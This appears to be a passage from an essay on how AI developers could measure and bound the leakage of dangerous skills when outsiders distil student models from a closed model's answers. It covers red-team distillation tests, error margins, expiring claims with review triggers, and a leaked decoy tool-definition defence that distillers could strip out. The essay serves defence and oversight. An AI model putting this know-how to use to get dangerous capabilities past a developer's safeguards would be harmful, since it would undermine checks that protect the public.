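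The 5,000 figure is the amount one research team happened to use, not a danger threshold, and the student models trained in that experiment may have been some way from useful to a weapon-maker. A smaller set might teach as much, and a different skill might need a larger one. The 99 per cent is also hypothetical here, since Anthropic's figure describes reasoning tokens, according to The Straits Times.

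Distillers can also choose which exchanges to keep collecting. If defences reduced a laboratory to 160,000 exchanges, it would need to use only about 3 per cent of them for chemistry to match the experiment's 5,000 questions. A limit on volume might therefore work fairly well against copying a model's general ability, which seems to take far more data, but poorly against the transfer of one narrow skill. A developer concerned about narrow dangerous skills would have to find out what a student model can learn from the exchanges that a distiller can still collect.

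### A limit on what a student gains

The developer can support a claim about leakage by distilling its own model before release. The claim would be that a student built from a named base model, with N of the developer's model's answers and a stated amount of computing power, gains no more than a set amount on tests of dangerous ability. Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and this would extend those tests to a model someone else might build.

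The red team would use the best open-weight model it can find as the student. It would collect N answers through the interface customers will use, with the same defences in place, choosing questions whose harmless answers would best teach the dangerous skill. It would then clean the data, fine-tune the student on it, continue with reinforcement learning, and test the result. As a control, it would train a second student the same way on answers from the best freely available teacher.

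At the answer lengths and list price assumed earlier, collecting 160,000 answers would cost a customer $8,000 to $40,000, while a developer would pay only its own running costs. Reinforcement learning would cost much more. The red team could also train students on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers to see how the gain changes. A limit on collection protects very little if the gain levels off early, but if the gain keeps rising, the developer has evidence that the limit is worth enforcing.

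The developer would have to allow for chance. Suppose the control student completes 30 per cent of 200 hazardous tasks, and the student trained on the closed model completes 35 per cent. The uncertainty in the difference, its standard error, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or nearly 5 percentage points. The measured gain of 5 points could easily be chance. But the true gain could also be as high as about 13 points, if the developer wants to be 95 per cent confident of not understating it. The result therefore wouldn't support a claim that the gain is below 10 points. Repeating the training several times would help, since students trained in the same way often score differently.

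The test also has to match the deployment. According to the essay on Fable's safeguards, when Fable 5's filters detect a request related to distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the customer is told. A red team that counted those requests as blocked would underestimate the leakage, because a distiller can train on Opus answers too.

Libon and colleagues report that a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, exposed a defence that secretly adds fabricated tool definitions to some sessions. If a developer had measured a student's gain while distillers did not know about such a defence, the result might not hold once distillers could recognise and remove the false material.

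Some distillers may train models in ways that a pre-release test can't reproduce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation can supply data for different stages of training, including pre-training, when a model learns from enormous collections of text. A red team can fine-tune an existing model in a few hours but can't usually afford to pre-train a new one. The developer could limit its claim to distillers who start from an existing model, and treat a large laboratory that does its own pre-training as a separate case.

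An outside group could invalidate the claim by training a better student model on the same number of answers. Evidence that the tests miss important steps could also invalidate it, for example if a grader overlooks half the mistakes in a chemical procedure. A student trained on two companies' answers might exceed the limit even if neither company's answers would be enough alone, so the test would ideally include data from other providers.

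This red-teaming creates a hazard, because a red team that succeeds has built a dangerous model without safeguards. The developer would need to protect that model as carefully as its own weights and delete it afterwards. The developer could publish the size of the gain and the amount of data without publishing the questions that worked best.

### A claim that expires

Even a good test covers only the base models that existed when the red team ran it. A developer can therefore claim that no student will cross a danger threshold before a certain date, and name events that would trigger an earlier review. The lag between open-weight and closed models helps to set the date, but the date should also leave the developer time to act before the danger arrives.

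Let w be the score of the best open-weight model on the dangerous task, G the gain that the red team measured, e a margin for error, r the rate at which open-weight scores rise each month, and d the number of months the developer needs to review the claim and respond. The review should start no later than the point at which

w = θ − G − e − r·d

where θ is the danger threshold. With invented values of θ = 60, G = 10, e = 4, r = 2 and d = 3, the review has to start when an open-weight model reaches 40. If the best one now scores 34, the claim is good for about three months. A developer that waited until a model reached 46 would have left itself no time at all, because G and e alone would bring a student to 60.

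This calculation assumes that G stays the same and that open-weight models improve smoothly. Neither is certain, so other events should also start a review: a stronger teacher going on sale, a new API feature, a published way around a defence, a campaign larger than N, or a period when monitoring failed.

A claim about leakage that is reviewed only on a fixed schedule could be out of date when it is published. Anthropic planned in February to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 also on 14 August, and weeks earlier independent researchers had shown that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from the leading models.

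The evidence for an expiring claim would include a record of how fast open-weight models have improved on the relevant tests, and proof that the developer notices the named events and responds on time. The claim would fail if a rival's models improved suddenly, or if the developer changed its thresholds when they became inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects leading laboratories to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but argues that they should honour it anyway, since that is the purpose of committing in advance.

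A distiller can store a model's answers and train on them years later. A laboratory could buy chemistry answers in 2026 and use them to train a much stronger base model in 2028, long after the developer had withdrawn the teacher. The developer could therefore keep a sample of the answers it has sold and, at each review, train the newest open-weight model on that sample. The answers might contribute less over time, because builders in 2028 will probably have better open-weight teachers, but the developer would have to measure that.

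Put together, a claim about leakage for a model on sale in October 2026 might read as follows, again with invented limits:

*Until 31 January 2027, no group outside our staff and approved partners can collect more than 200,000 answers from this model. A student trained on that many answers, starting from any open-weight model now available and using up to $5 million of computing power, would remain below our threshold for help with chemical weapons. We will review this claim within two weeks if an open-weight model reaches a score of 40 on our test, or if we find a larger collection.*

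A reader can tell what would make each sentence of the statement false. The first depends on the test campaigns, the second on the distilled students, and the last on whether the developer watches for those events and keeps its word. The statement explicitly excludes laboratories that can spend $50 million on training and help with cyberattacks, which would need its own threshold and tests.

Outsiders would still need to check the evidence, much of which a developer would have good reason to keep secret. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some authority over the company, can request an external review of a Risk Report but didn't do so in August, according to Mowshowitz. A government institute could run the distillation test itself with registered access to the model and publish only whether the student stayed below the threshold. The British and American institutes tested Kimi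 K3 together, so they already have some of the staff and tests for hazardous abilities that they would need, though building a student model would be much more work than testing one.
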